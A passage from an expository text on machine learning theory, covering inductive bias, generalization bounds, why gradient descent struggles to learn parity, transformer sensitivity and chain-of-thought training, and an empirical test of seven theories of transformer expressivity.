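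So a learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others. Tom Mitchell defined the idea in 1980 and, as *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts, proved that a learner without one cannot do better than memorisation. The right bias can help a great deal. Suppose a learner knows that the target is among 2¹⁰⁰ functions, the number that 100 bits can describe, and picks any of these that fits 1,000 random examples. A function that is wrong on more than 8 per cent of inputs has less than a 0.92¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of fitting them all, or about 6 in 10³⁷. The list contains only about 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions, so the chance that any such function fits all the examples is less than one in a million.

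A thousand examples are plenty here, although the average over all labellings for the same problem was 50 per cent. The calculation assumes that the learner can find a function on the list that fits the examples. Sometimes it can't do so in any feasible time. Zhao notes that cryptographic functions can be unlearnable even though they are computable.

One can still estimate a trained network's accuracy to within about one percentage point by testing it on 10,000 fresh examples from the same distribution, whatever the target and however large the network. The theorems limit what one can guarantee about that accuracy before testing.

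### White's theorem and the missing rate

White (1990), in *Connectionist nonparametric regression*, proved that networks can learn any of a very broad range of functions if they grow with the sample. As Barron summarises the theorem, the overall error tends to zero as the numbers of examples and hidden units both increase. The network has to grow slowly enough for the number of examples to keep up with the number of weights.

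This establishes consistency, the fifth item on Shalizi's list. It doesn't establish the later items, because it assumes the learner finds the weights that minimise the loss, which gradient descent may fail to do. Statisticians have since proved consistency for certain very large networks fitted by gradient descent from a suitable random start. The theorem also doesn't help with inputs that never occur, such as (1,1) in the OR/XOR example.

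The theorem also gives no sample size that works for all targets. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the target has a million narrow bumps side by side, each pointing up or down according to a coin toss. The function is continuous, so a growing network will learn it given enough examples. After 1,000 examples, however, the learner has seen at most 1,000 bumps and has no information about the direction of at least 999,000 others. For any sample size, some target has too many bumps to learn, so the number of examples needed depends on the target and has no upper limit.

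A useful rate has to come from an assumption about the target. Barron's bound on the total error, described earlier, depends on C, which measures how strongly the target oscillates. With the best number of hidden units, the bound for d inputs and n examples becomes

2C·√(d·log n / n), up to a constant factor.

Quadrupling the number of examples then roughly halves the bound. *Convergence Rates for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Networks* similarly derives rates for smooth functions by combining bounds on the approximation error and the estimation error. For the million bumps, C is so large that the bound is useless without a huge sample. Such bounds are therefore useful in practice only if real targets resemble the functions for which the bounds are small, rather than the bumps.

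### The preference for simple functions

Most researchers think real targets are very different from random ones. A random labelling of all 20-bit strings takes about a million bits to write down. But suppose each string consists of two ten-bit numbers, and the label records whether their sum is too large for ten bits. Schoolbook addition computes this label by applying one carrying rule, with eight cases, ten times. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* argues that the functions people care about generally have this sort of structure and can be broken into parts and computed step by step.

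A network can exploit such structure only if it prefers functions that have it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias: the model class stays large, but among functions that fit equally well the learner prefers the simpler ones. His main example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that rises steeply with the power of x:

penalty = Σⱼ γʲ·wⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ > 1.

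Suppose the data are the three points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Infinitely many polynomials of degree at most 15 pass through them. One is x + 5(x³ − x), which equals 32 at x = 2. With γ = 10, the polynomial with the smallest penalty is about 0.99x + 0.0099x³ plus smaller terms. It equals 2.06 at x = 2, close to the value of 2 on the straight line y = x. The penalty still allows more curved fits when the data require them. In Wilson's experiments, a polynomial with this kind of penalty could also fit pure noise, so networks are not the only models that combine good generalization with the ability to fit noise, as Zhang and colleagues found networks do.

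Wilson goes further and argues that well-established theorems explain the combination. Give each function h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n].

If simpler functions get more weight, for instance P(h) = 2⁻ᵇ for a function that takes b bits to describe, a short description brings a strong guarantee. The size of the whole model class does not appear. With 50,000 examples, a perfect fit to the training data and 95 per cent confidence, the bound works out as follows:

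| Length of the description | Bound on the true error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8% |
| 10,000 bits | 26% |
| 100,000 bits | 83% |
| 166,000 bits | 107% |
| 53 million bits | 1,913% |

The last row is small Inception with every weight stored in 32 bits, and its bound is above 100 per cent and therefore meaningless. Getting a better bound requires compressing the trained network. For nearly all random labellings, compression can't bring the bound below 100 per cent, because randomly assigning one of ten classes to each of 50,000 photographs produces about 166,000 bits of information, and any function that reproduces the labels has to contain it. With true labels, compression can work. Wilson cites a related bound by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR10 to 16.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had written that no precise measure was yet known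 by which such enormous models are simple. Wilson answers that the length of a compressed description is such a measure, and it does distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a function "simple" involves an unstated assumption, because how simple an individual function is depends on the language used to describe it. XOR, for example, takes one symbol in a language that has a symbol for it and more in a language that doesn't. They also argue that bounds like Wilson's are strong only when functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, a condition that depends on the data and that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

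Both sides are right about the mathematics. If a short description fits many examples, the bound holds without assuming that the world is simple, as long as the examples are drawn independently from the distribution in question and the description language was fixed in advance. But the theorem doesn't explain why such a description of frogs and trucks exists, or why training finds it. A full explanation of the networks' success needs both facts, and the evidence for them is empirical.

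Part of the mechanism is clear in linear models. Suppose the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only example has inputs (1, 2) and answer 5. Weights of (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−95, 50) all fit. Gradient descent from zero always adds multiples of the example's inputs, so it can only move along the direction (1, 2). It stops at weights (1, 2), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues found that the size of the weights was a poor predictor of accuracy. On images of handwritten digits, one preprocessing method raised the size of the weights in the smallest exact fit from 220 to 390, yet the error rate fell from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

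The preference may also come mostly from the network design. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights, without gradient descent, until some fitted the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. On this account, functions that work well on new data take up far more of the space of possible weights than functions that fit only the training examples.

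*Deep learning as program synthesis*, a 2026 essay by Zach Furman, proposes that networks succeed because training in effect searches for short programs that explain the data. Furman's best evidence comes from small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap round to 0 after 112. About 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers serve as training examples. A network soon memorises these, while its accuracy on the other pairs stays at chance. Much later, when the training loss is already close to its minimum, accuracy on the other pairs jumps to nearly 100 per cent.

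Researchers who examined the weights found out what had changed. The later network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, and combines the angles of a and b by trigonometric identities. It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is largest when c is the correct sum. For a wrong answer, the cosines for different values of k tend to cancel. This method works for pairs that the network has never seen, whereas a stored table of pairs does not.

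The modular addition result is strong evidence that a network can move from a memorised table to a general method when both fit the training examples, but it is weaker evidence about networks in general, because modular addition has an unusually short and exact rule. Furman also describes an image classifier whose car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which is closer to practical use. He still presents the idea as a hypothesis and writes that the evidence does not establish a consistent bias towards simplicity.

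A preference for simple functions does not always lead to the correct one. In the example of the three voters, it led a network to a formula that was correct on all the training data but gave the wrong majority on other inputs. The bounds don't cover such cases, because they apply to new examples from the same distribution as the training data.

### The Ingenia theorem

Results that hold for all distributions also appear in arguments about AI as a whole. In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues announced a proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that no method can do it in feasible time as the problem grows. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

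The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways in which people behave in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that does slightly better than chance. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of human-like ones in situation s, the requirement is

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

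For instance, if 3 out of 100 possible replies are human-like, her program must choose one of them slightly more than 3 per cent of the time. This requirement is lenient, since the margin ε(n) may shrink as the size n of the situations grows, though not too fast, and she need not succeed on every attempt.

A fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe no fast method can solve. In that problem, one can sample inputs labeled 0 or 1 and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One could run Ingenia's method on these samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. So if computer scientists are right, Ingenia's method doesn't exist. Her difficulty is computation, since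 she can have all the examples she wants.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the argument switches from one problem to another. It starts with the distribution of human behaviour, but the hard problem involves any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that works for human behaviour need not work for every such distribution. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from all of them, which is much less surprising.

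Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet". The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet networks have learned to do it. The argument would even apply to deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A general problem can be hard while particular cases of it are easy, so a proof that a particular case is hard must use some property of that case.

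This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases after all. Guerzhoy replies that this is far from obvious, because human working memory is small. People usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the data include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. The repaired proof would also have to account for a learner whose inductive bias suits human behaviour, as the design of image classifiers suits photographs.

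Some cognitive scientists still cite the theorem as established, while *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses it as an example of how stating an argument formally can expose a flaw. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable. That depends on the structure of the behaviour and on the learner, and the proof describes neither.

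## Parity: a small network exists and gradient descent misses it

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise. For two bits, parity is XOR. Parity is one of the few functions for which researchers can write down a small network that computes it and explain in detail why ordinary training often doesn't find that network.

Let s be the number of 1s among n bits. The network has n threshold units, each of which adds up all the bits, and the i-th unit switches on when s ≥ i. The output weights alternate between +1 and −1. For three bits, the output is

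[s≥1] − [s≥2] + [s≥3],

where a bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise:

| s | [s≥1] | [s≥2] | [s≥3] | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each additional 1 in the input switches on one more unit, which flips the output. For 50 bits the network has 50 units and 2,600 constants, while the truth table has about 10¹⁵ rows. With zero weights on some of the bits, the network computes the parity of the rest, so the same design works for every subset.

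Gradient descent can't train threshold units, because a small change to their weights almost never changes their output. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, therefore build a version from ReLU units. For each even number 2i, three units compute

ReLU(s − 2i + ½) − 2·ReLU(s − 2i) + ReLU(s − 2i − ½),

which is ½ when s = 2i and 0 at every other whole number. About 3n/2 units are enough to detect all the even counts.

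### A gradient that hardly depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then tried to train such a network. They labelled uniformly random inputs by the parity of a randomly chosen subset of the d input bits. The network had 10d hidden ReLU units, more than six times as many as it needed. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing within any reasonable training time.

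Their explanation starts with the 2ⁿ candidate parities that could be the target, one for each subset of the n bits. The labels are +1 for even and −1 for odd. The parity of the first bit and the parity of the first two bits agree when the second bit is 0 and disagree when it is 1, so they agree on exactly half of all inputs. The same holds for any two different candidates, because their product is itself a parity, over the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, and is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. Under uniform inputs, any two different candidates are therefore uncorrelated.

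Now take a network with output p(x), a target h(x) and the loss ½(p(x) − h(x))². If g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with some weight w, the slope of the expected loss is

∂L/∂w = E[p(x)·g(x)] − E[h(x)·g(x)].

The target appears only in the second term, which is its correlation with g. Because the candidates are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem limits the sum of the squared correlations over all 2ⁿ of them:

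Σₕ E[h(x)·g(x)]² ≤ E[g(x)²].

A function g can correlate strongly with a few parities or weakly with many, but the total is limited. The average over all candidates is therefore at most E[g(x)²]/2ⁿ. Adding this up over all the weights gives the result:

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ⁿ,

where G² is the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output. The bound holds at any setting of the weights and for any differentiable network, however deep or wide. Taking square roots gives the typical effect of the target on the gradient:

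| Bits | Candidate parities | Effect of the target, as a share of G |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | at most 3% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | at most 0.003% |
| 50 | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | at most 0.000003% |

In the last row, the effect is about as small as the rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Sampling error hides it too, because an average over m examples is off by roughly G/√m. Detecting an effect this small takes about 2⁵⁰ examples, so a computer that processed a million examples a second would need about 36 years to compute one useful step.

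Training therefore follows nearly the same path whichever parity is the target, and it can end near the target for only a tiny fraction of the possible parities. In the OR/XOR example, the learner received identical examples for both targets, whereas here any two targets give different labels on half of the inputs. That difference almost disappears when gradient descent averages over the examples.

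Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that gradient descent's failure on parity is not caused by bad local minima, which are settings of the weights where every small change raises the loss although much better settings exist elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) supports them with a proof for a tree-shaped type of network. For parity, that network has no bad local minima, at least among weights of minimum size. But from a certain half-learned state, every downhill path is extremely flat, of order at least n/2. Roughly, a small step of size t lowers the loss by only about t^(n/2), which is 10⁻²⁵ for 50 bits and a step of 0.1.

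An exact gradient would still differ slightly between targets, so a theorem about training needs an assumption about precision. Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that if the gradients contain certain exponentially small errors, no method that relies on them can learn a random parity over a fixed share of the bits in a polynomial number of steps. The result also covers training on a finite sample. Unlike ordinary rounding errors, these errors may be chosen to hide the target as well as possible. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has a similar theorem with larger errors that shrink only polynomially.

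### Sixty examples and some algebra

A different algorithm solves the same problem almost at once. Let vᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the unknown subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then a linear equation in the v's, with addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three bits and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0, where 1 means odd:

v₁ + v₂ = 1

v₂ + v₃ = 1

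v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 1. The second then gives v₂ = 0 and the first gives v₁ = 1, so the target is the parity of bits 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. For 50 bits, 60 random examples determine the subset more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The number of operations grows as the cube of the number of bits, so a laptop can solve the 50-bit problem in well under a second.

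Very few examples are enough to determine the target here. Unlike the arbitrary labellings in the no-free-lunch theorems, the target takes only 50 bits to describe. The network can also represent it, so the failure lies in the training algorithm. Gaussian elimination combines individual examples, whereas gradient descent uses only their average effect on the loss.

But elimination needs correct labels. If one label in ten is wrong, 50 equations are all correct about once in 200 tries, and 500 equations about once in 10²³. The true parity can still be identified in principle, because it matches 90 per cent of the labels and every other candidate matches about half, but no known method finds it quickly. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives the running time of the best known algorithm for d bits as 2 to the power O(d/log d), which is close to exponential.

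Even with clean labels, the failure depends on how the gradients are used. The gradient on a single example depends on that example's label, so the label can usually be recovered from the gradient, the input and the weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that the right algorithm could therefore reconstruct a parity from gradients on individual inputs. In their view, the variance argument strongly suggests that stochastic gradient descent should fail but does not prove it. They also show that a specially constructed network, trained on one example at a time, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Such a network is impractical, but its existence disproves the general claim that networks trained with gradients cannot learn parity.

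### Deep functions that deep networks fail to learn

In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) describe a larger pattern that parity belongs to. Their central notion is weak approximation. A model class weakly approximates a family of functions if, for each function in the family, it contains one that does slightly better than a trivial guess, by a margin that shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial. They prove, under technical conditions, that if three-layer networks can't weakly approximate a family, gradient descent from a standard random start can't train a deep network to learn it, even if the deep network can represent every function in it exactly.

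The best example is a function that Telgarsky introduced to show the value of depth. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ stripes of equal width, which alternate between +1 and −1. A deep network can compute it by using one layer of two ReLU units to fold the interval in half. Each further layer doubles the number of stripes, so about 20 layers produce a million of them. A network with one hidden layer needs about a million units, because each unit adds at most one bend. Yet Malach and colleagues prove that the deep network's gradient is exponentially small near a standard starting point, so training makes almost no progress.

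People often use results of this kind, called depth separations, to explain why deep networks work so well. The theorem weakens that explanation, because gradient descent can't learn the functions that shallow networks approximate worst. Depth may still help with functions that a shallow network can approximate only partly and a deep one can approximate fully. Malach and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can learn several well-known functions that appear to be of this sort. Their theorem is also limited because it assumes exact gradients and smooth activation functions, and because its three-layer networks may have width exponential in the number of inputs.

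For parity they use a different result, about statistical-query algorithms, which receive only approximate averages over the data, never single examples. Most standard learning methods can be adapted to work this way. Such an algorithm can weakly learn a family of functions efficiently if and only if some polynomial-sized set of fixed features, with adjustable weights on top, weakly approximates the family. Fixed features fail on parity for the same reason the gradient does. Each feature's total correlation with the 2ⁿ candidate parities is limited, so a polynomial number of features can do noticeably better than guessing on only a small fraction of the parities.

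### One parity or all of them

These results concern a target drawn from a large family and prove nothing about a single known function. With one candidate instead of 2ⁿ, the variance bound becomes G², which is no restriction. A learner could simply output that function, like the program that prints XOR. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the difficulty lies in the random choice of the subset. The full parity, taken over all n bits, is one fixed function, and they note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads the bits in order, can learn it.

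The starting weights can affect whether an ordinary network learns the full parity. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and inputs written as +1 and −1. If each weight into the hidden layer starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the layer has on the order of d⁴ units for d input bits, one step of gradient descent on the output weights is enough for perfect accuracy.

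This works because the starting weights already nearly solve the problem. The weighted sum in a hidden unit equals the number of positions where input and weights agree minus the number where they disagree. For given weights, this sum determines whether the number of disagreements is even or odd, and therefore the parity of the input. The output layer only has to combine these sums. Starting all the weights at 1 also works, for the same reason.

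With starting weights from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which is much closer to common practice, the sums no longer line up in this way. Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a little added noise and a particular loss function then does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps. They also find that adding Gaussian noise of size about 1/d to the ±1 weights does not prevent learning, but adding a sufficiently large constant amount does. This kind of training therefore provably fails on one fixed function, though the proof covers only one kind of network and initialization.

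Parities of a few bits are also much easier to learn. If the unknown subset has a fixed size k as d grows, ordinary two-layer networks can learn the parity from roughly dᵏ⁻¹ examples. For d = 50, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 2,500 examples when k = 3 and about six million when k = 5. The severe hardness results for unknown subsets apply only when k grows with d.

### Sensitivity in transformers

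Most work on transformers and parity concerns the full parity, so the argument from 2ⁿ candidates doesn't apply. Experimenters have still repeatedly found that transformers learn full parity poorly, and that those that learn it on short strings fail on longer ones. Older recurrent networks learn it easily.

Transformers can express parity. The first constructions had two or three layers but relied on unusual features, such as a position code that depends on the length of the whole string. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, give a more realistic construction with four layers, standard softmax attention and position codes that don't depend on the length. They also prove that one layer is never enough, so the earlier two-layer construction has the fewest layers possible.

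The proof for one layer uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flipping would change the output, averaged over all inputs. For three bits, parity has average sensitivity 3, because flipping any bit changes it. A function that just outputs the first bit has average sensitivity 1. Majority has 1.5, because the strings 000 and 111 have no sensitive bits and each of the other six has two. For n bits, parity has average sensitivity n, while majority has only about √n. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer also can't grow much faster than √n.

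*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) uses the same quantity to explain why deeper transformers are hard to train on parity. An attention layer takes weighted averages over tokens, and in a long string of n bits, changing one bit usually changes such an average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the transformer has to magnify this change in a later operation until it flips the output. Layer normalization can do that because it divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation, which makes small differences large when the standard deviation is close to zero. But the weights have to be set precisely to keep the standard deviation that small on the relevant strings.

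A transformer that computes parity is therefore very sensitive to changes in its weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that, if the transformer is wide enough for its depth, even a tiny random change to its weights changes its outputs on sufficiently long strings by a mean square of about 1. A network that always outputs 0 has the same mean squared error, since the correct answers are +1 and −1. Weights that compute parity exist, but they lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss.

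Their experiments fit this account. The researchers trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Among the runs that succeeded, the pit for parity became steadily sharper as the strings grew longer. For three other functions (majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits), the pit was flatter by orders of magnitude and changed little. At 25 bits, the transformers that learned parity did so suddenly, and the sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. So training can sometimes find the pit at this length. The theorem describes the shape of the loss for very long strings and does not track the steps of gradient descent.

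Transformers also have an inductive bias towards low sensitivity. When Hahn and Rofin trained them on part of the truth table of a random ten-bit function, the networks filled in the rest with a less sensitive function than the true one. Hahn and Rofin connect this to the preference for formulas with little weight on products of many variables, seen in the three-voter example. But the two preferences can conflict. In that example, the majority function has an average sensitivity of 1.5 by Hahn and Rofin's formula, while the wrong formula that training favoured has 2.5.

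In June 2026, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a stronger statement about random weights. They count the strings on which no single flip changes the output. With probability 1, a transformer with random weights has many such strings at every sufficiently large length. Parity has none at any length. The weights that compute it for arbitrarily long strings, with a fixed margin of confidence, therefore form a set of measure zero, and a random start almost surely misses them. (The four-layer construction doesn't contradict this, because it accepts any margin, however small, and allows position codes to grow.)

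This theorem is hard to use as an explanation for the failures because it applies equally to the first bit, which also has no such strings and which transformers learn easily at moderate lengths. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the theorem being about very long strings. Training also differs from a random draw because it can reach a set of measure zero. For example, gradient descent on the loss (w − 3)² converges to w = 3, a single point on a line. However, Kövér and colleagues found that the preference for low sensitivity persisted after training, and that trained transformers failed on parity but succeeded on majority. Hahn and Rofin's average sensitivity separates parity from the first bit, so it fits the practical results better. An October 2026 comparison of seven theories of this sort tests how well they predict training in general.

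### Labels for the intermediate steps

People find the parity of a long string by going through it one bit at a time and remembering whether the count of ones so far is odd. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write out these running parities, a form of chain of thought, the loss minimum stayed flat even for strings of about 300 bits.

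For an unknown subset, the usual scheme is a tree that takes the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of those results, and so on up to the answer. With 32 relevant bits, this takes 31 small steps. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that a recurrent network trained with labels for every step learns the parity of half the bits in a polynomial number of updates. During training, the network receives the correct earlier results at each step. On a new input it has to use its own earlier results, but the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. If each of 31 steps fails once in a thousand cases, the answer is wrong at most 3.1 per cent of the time.

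The variance bound shows why the steps help. 50 bits form only 1,225 pairs, so the bound on the signal for the first step is G²/1,225 instead of G²/10¹⁵. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with labelled steps, a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update. They designed this transformer for the task, with a feed-forward layer that already computes the parity of two bits, so training only has to find which positions to combine. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) reports that transformers trained on intermediate steps for parity need exponentially fewer examples than transformers trained without them. For the full parity, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning bound with a chain of thought than without one.

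The remedy also works when the network has to learn what the bits are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several small images, each of a sloping line, and asked whether the number of lines sloping a certain way was odd or even. Trained only on the final answers, the network succeeded with one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. With an additional label for each image, 2,500 steps were enough. Outside parity, Wies and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models added eight-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy when trained on intermediate calculations and about 35 per cent when trained without them. They also extend their theorem to every function computable in polynomial time, provided that the training data include enough of the intermediate results.

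However, anyone who writes the parity of bits 7 and 19 as the label for a first step must already know that both bits belong to the subset. For a random parity, such labels nearly reveal the answer, so the theorems show that gradient descent can use these steps, but not that it can discover them. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) tries to do without labels for the intermediate results. It trains a transformer in phases, adding one bit to the parity each time, and lets the model form its own intermediate tokens, which are lists of numbers instead of words. This did substantially better on subset parities than training on the same sequence of problems without such tokens. But someone still has to choose the sequence, and for an unknown subset that again requires knowing which bits to start with.

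## Seven theories of transformers tested by training

A theory that explains parity may fail on other functions. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) worked out what each of seven general theories of transformers predicts for 19 tasks, then trained transformers to test the predictions.

Six of the seven theories are about expressivity. Each replaces the transformer with a simpler mathematical model that is easier to analyse, such as a circuit of logic gates. If that model can do a task at every input length, the theory predicts that the task will be easy for transformers, and otherwise that it will be hard. These predictions don't take training into account. The seventh, Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory, is about what transformers learn, and it gives predictions for only nine of the tasks.

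| Theory | What stands in for the transformer | Tasks predicted easy |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | A network whose attention heads each read a single position; it can track the order of symbols but can't count in cycles | 8 of 19 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers | 13 of 19 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits, plus gates that check whether a weighted sum passes a threshold | 17 of 19 |
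| C-RASP | Programs that carry information between positions only by counting, as in "how many 1s so far?" | 7 of 19 |
| MPC | Many computers with small memories that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | 17 of 19 |
| BAPO | A text cut in two, with only a short summary and a few chosen tokens passing from the first part to the second | 13 of 19 |
| Sensitivity | Nothing; the theory looks only at the task's average sensitivity | 8 of 9 |

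The tasks include finding the majority in a string of bits, predicting which brackets may legally come next, adding binary numbers, looking up the symbol at a given position, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. Altabaa and colleagues tested them in three ways.

For the same-length test, they trained a transformer with 4 layers and about three million weights on inputs of one size, between 8 and 256, and tested it on new inputs of that size. They varied the number of training examples from 256 to 65,536, and each time trained for 2,048 steps from five random starts. They counted a task as easy if at least one run solved it at size 256.

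For the longer-input test, they trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256. They tried 27 designs, which combined three network sizes with nine ways of encoding each token's position, and counted a task as solved if any of the 135 runs succeeded. They also described the tasks in plain English, with three solved examples, to five ready-made language models, including GPT-5. They turned off step-by-step reasoning because the theories describe a single pass through the network. A yes/no task counted as solved if at least 95 per cent of the answers were right.

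### Why "hard" was the safer prediction

Adding up the results for all seven theories gives these totals:

| Test | "Hard" predictions that held | "Easy" predictions that held | Tasks that proved hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 34 of 40 | 47 of 83 | 11 of 19 |
| Longer inputs | 27 of 34 | 33 of 68 | 10 of 16 |
| Language models | 38 of 40 | 11 of 69 | 15 of 17 |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks, most of which proved hard. In the same-length test, a rule that called every task hard would have been right 11 times out of 19. TC⁰ and MPC were each right 10 times, and C-RASP did best, with 16 correct predictions. The theories' "hard" predictions were right 85 per cent of the time in this test, against 58 per cent for the rule. With the language models, they barely beat it.

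The rest of the gap reflects what the proofs establish. TC⁰ threshold circuits can simulate any transformer whose numbers have limited precision, so these transformers can't do a task that the circuits can't. But a transformer may still be unable to do a task that the circuits can do, so "easy" under TC⁰ means only that nobody has ruled the task out. C-RASP gives a stronger guarantee, because every C-RASP program translates into a transformer that does the same thing. However, the translation sets the weights by hand, and training may never find them. BAPO has no proven link to transformers in either direction.

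In these tests, "hard" means unsolved within a fixed budget. For example, one task was to look up two or three bits and report whether all of them were 1. The networks succeeded only up to a maximum size of between 16 and 64, depending on the version of the task. Altabaa and colleagues think the networks would succeed at larger sizes with more data.

### Majority, one hop and position codes

The "hard" predictions that failed usually did so because the simplified model leaves something out. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO all predict that majority is hard, yet small transformers learned it at every size, and some trained on at most 32 bits still solved it at 256. In Star-free and AC⁰, an attention head reads a single position, whereas a real head takes a weighted average. On 1 0 1 1 0, a head that attends equally to all five bits outputs 0.6, and a later layer only has to check whether this is at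 least 0.5. BAPO allows a fixed amount of information to pass from one part of the text to the next, and a count needs more as the text grows, but counting the 1s in a string of 256 bits takes only about eight bits of information.

C-RASP's clearest failure is one-hop induction, which means finding the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and reporting what came after it. In the sequence

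b c d a b d a

the final "a" last occurred in fourth place, and "b" followed it, so the answer is "b". A second hop starts from that "b", goes back to the "b" at the beginning, and gives "c". C-RASP is the only one of the theories to predict that even one hop is hard. Small transformers solved it at every size, and 5 of the 27 designs also handled inputs up to 256 after training on short ones.

C-RASP fails here because its counts can't depend on what the network is looking for. Altabaa and colleagues prove how much this costs. Suppose a text lists 2ᵐ names, each with a value of +1 or −1, and then asks for the value of one name. A single ordinary attention head can compare the question with every name, and needs a width of only m + 2. A C-RASP program has to do its counting before the question arrives, so its counts must preserve the answers to all possible questions. This takes at least

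2ᵐ / log₂(2ᵐ + 1)

counters. For about a million names (m = 20), that is some 52,000 counters, against a width of 22.

In experiments with up to 64 names, transformers with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent in every run, while those restricted to equal attention fell to about 55 per cent. But one of the restricted networks had a width of 256, and a counting program for 64 names needs only 64 counters, so that network could probably have represented a solution. Its failure may come from training.

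Position encoding also had a large effect, which none of the theories accounts for. On inputs longer than those in training, sinusoidal codes worked for looking up symbols, and codes for the distance between tokens worked for one-hop induction. For brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, only one of the 135 runs succeeded, and its network had no position codes. That network trained on at most 32 pairs of brackets and succeeded with 256. In the same-length test, a network with rotary codes, which are common in language models, failed at 256 pairs even though it had trained on strings of that length. The position code is thus part of the inductive bias, and no single code suited every task.

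### Failing on the training data

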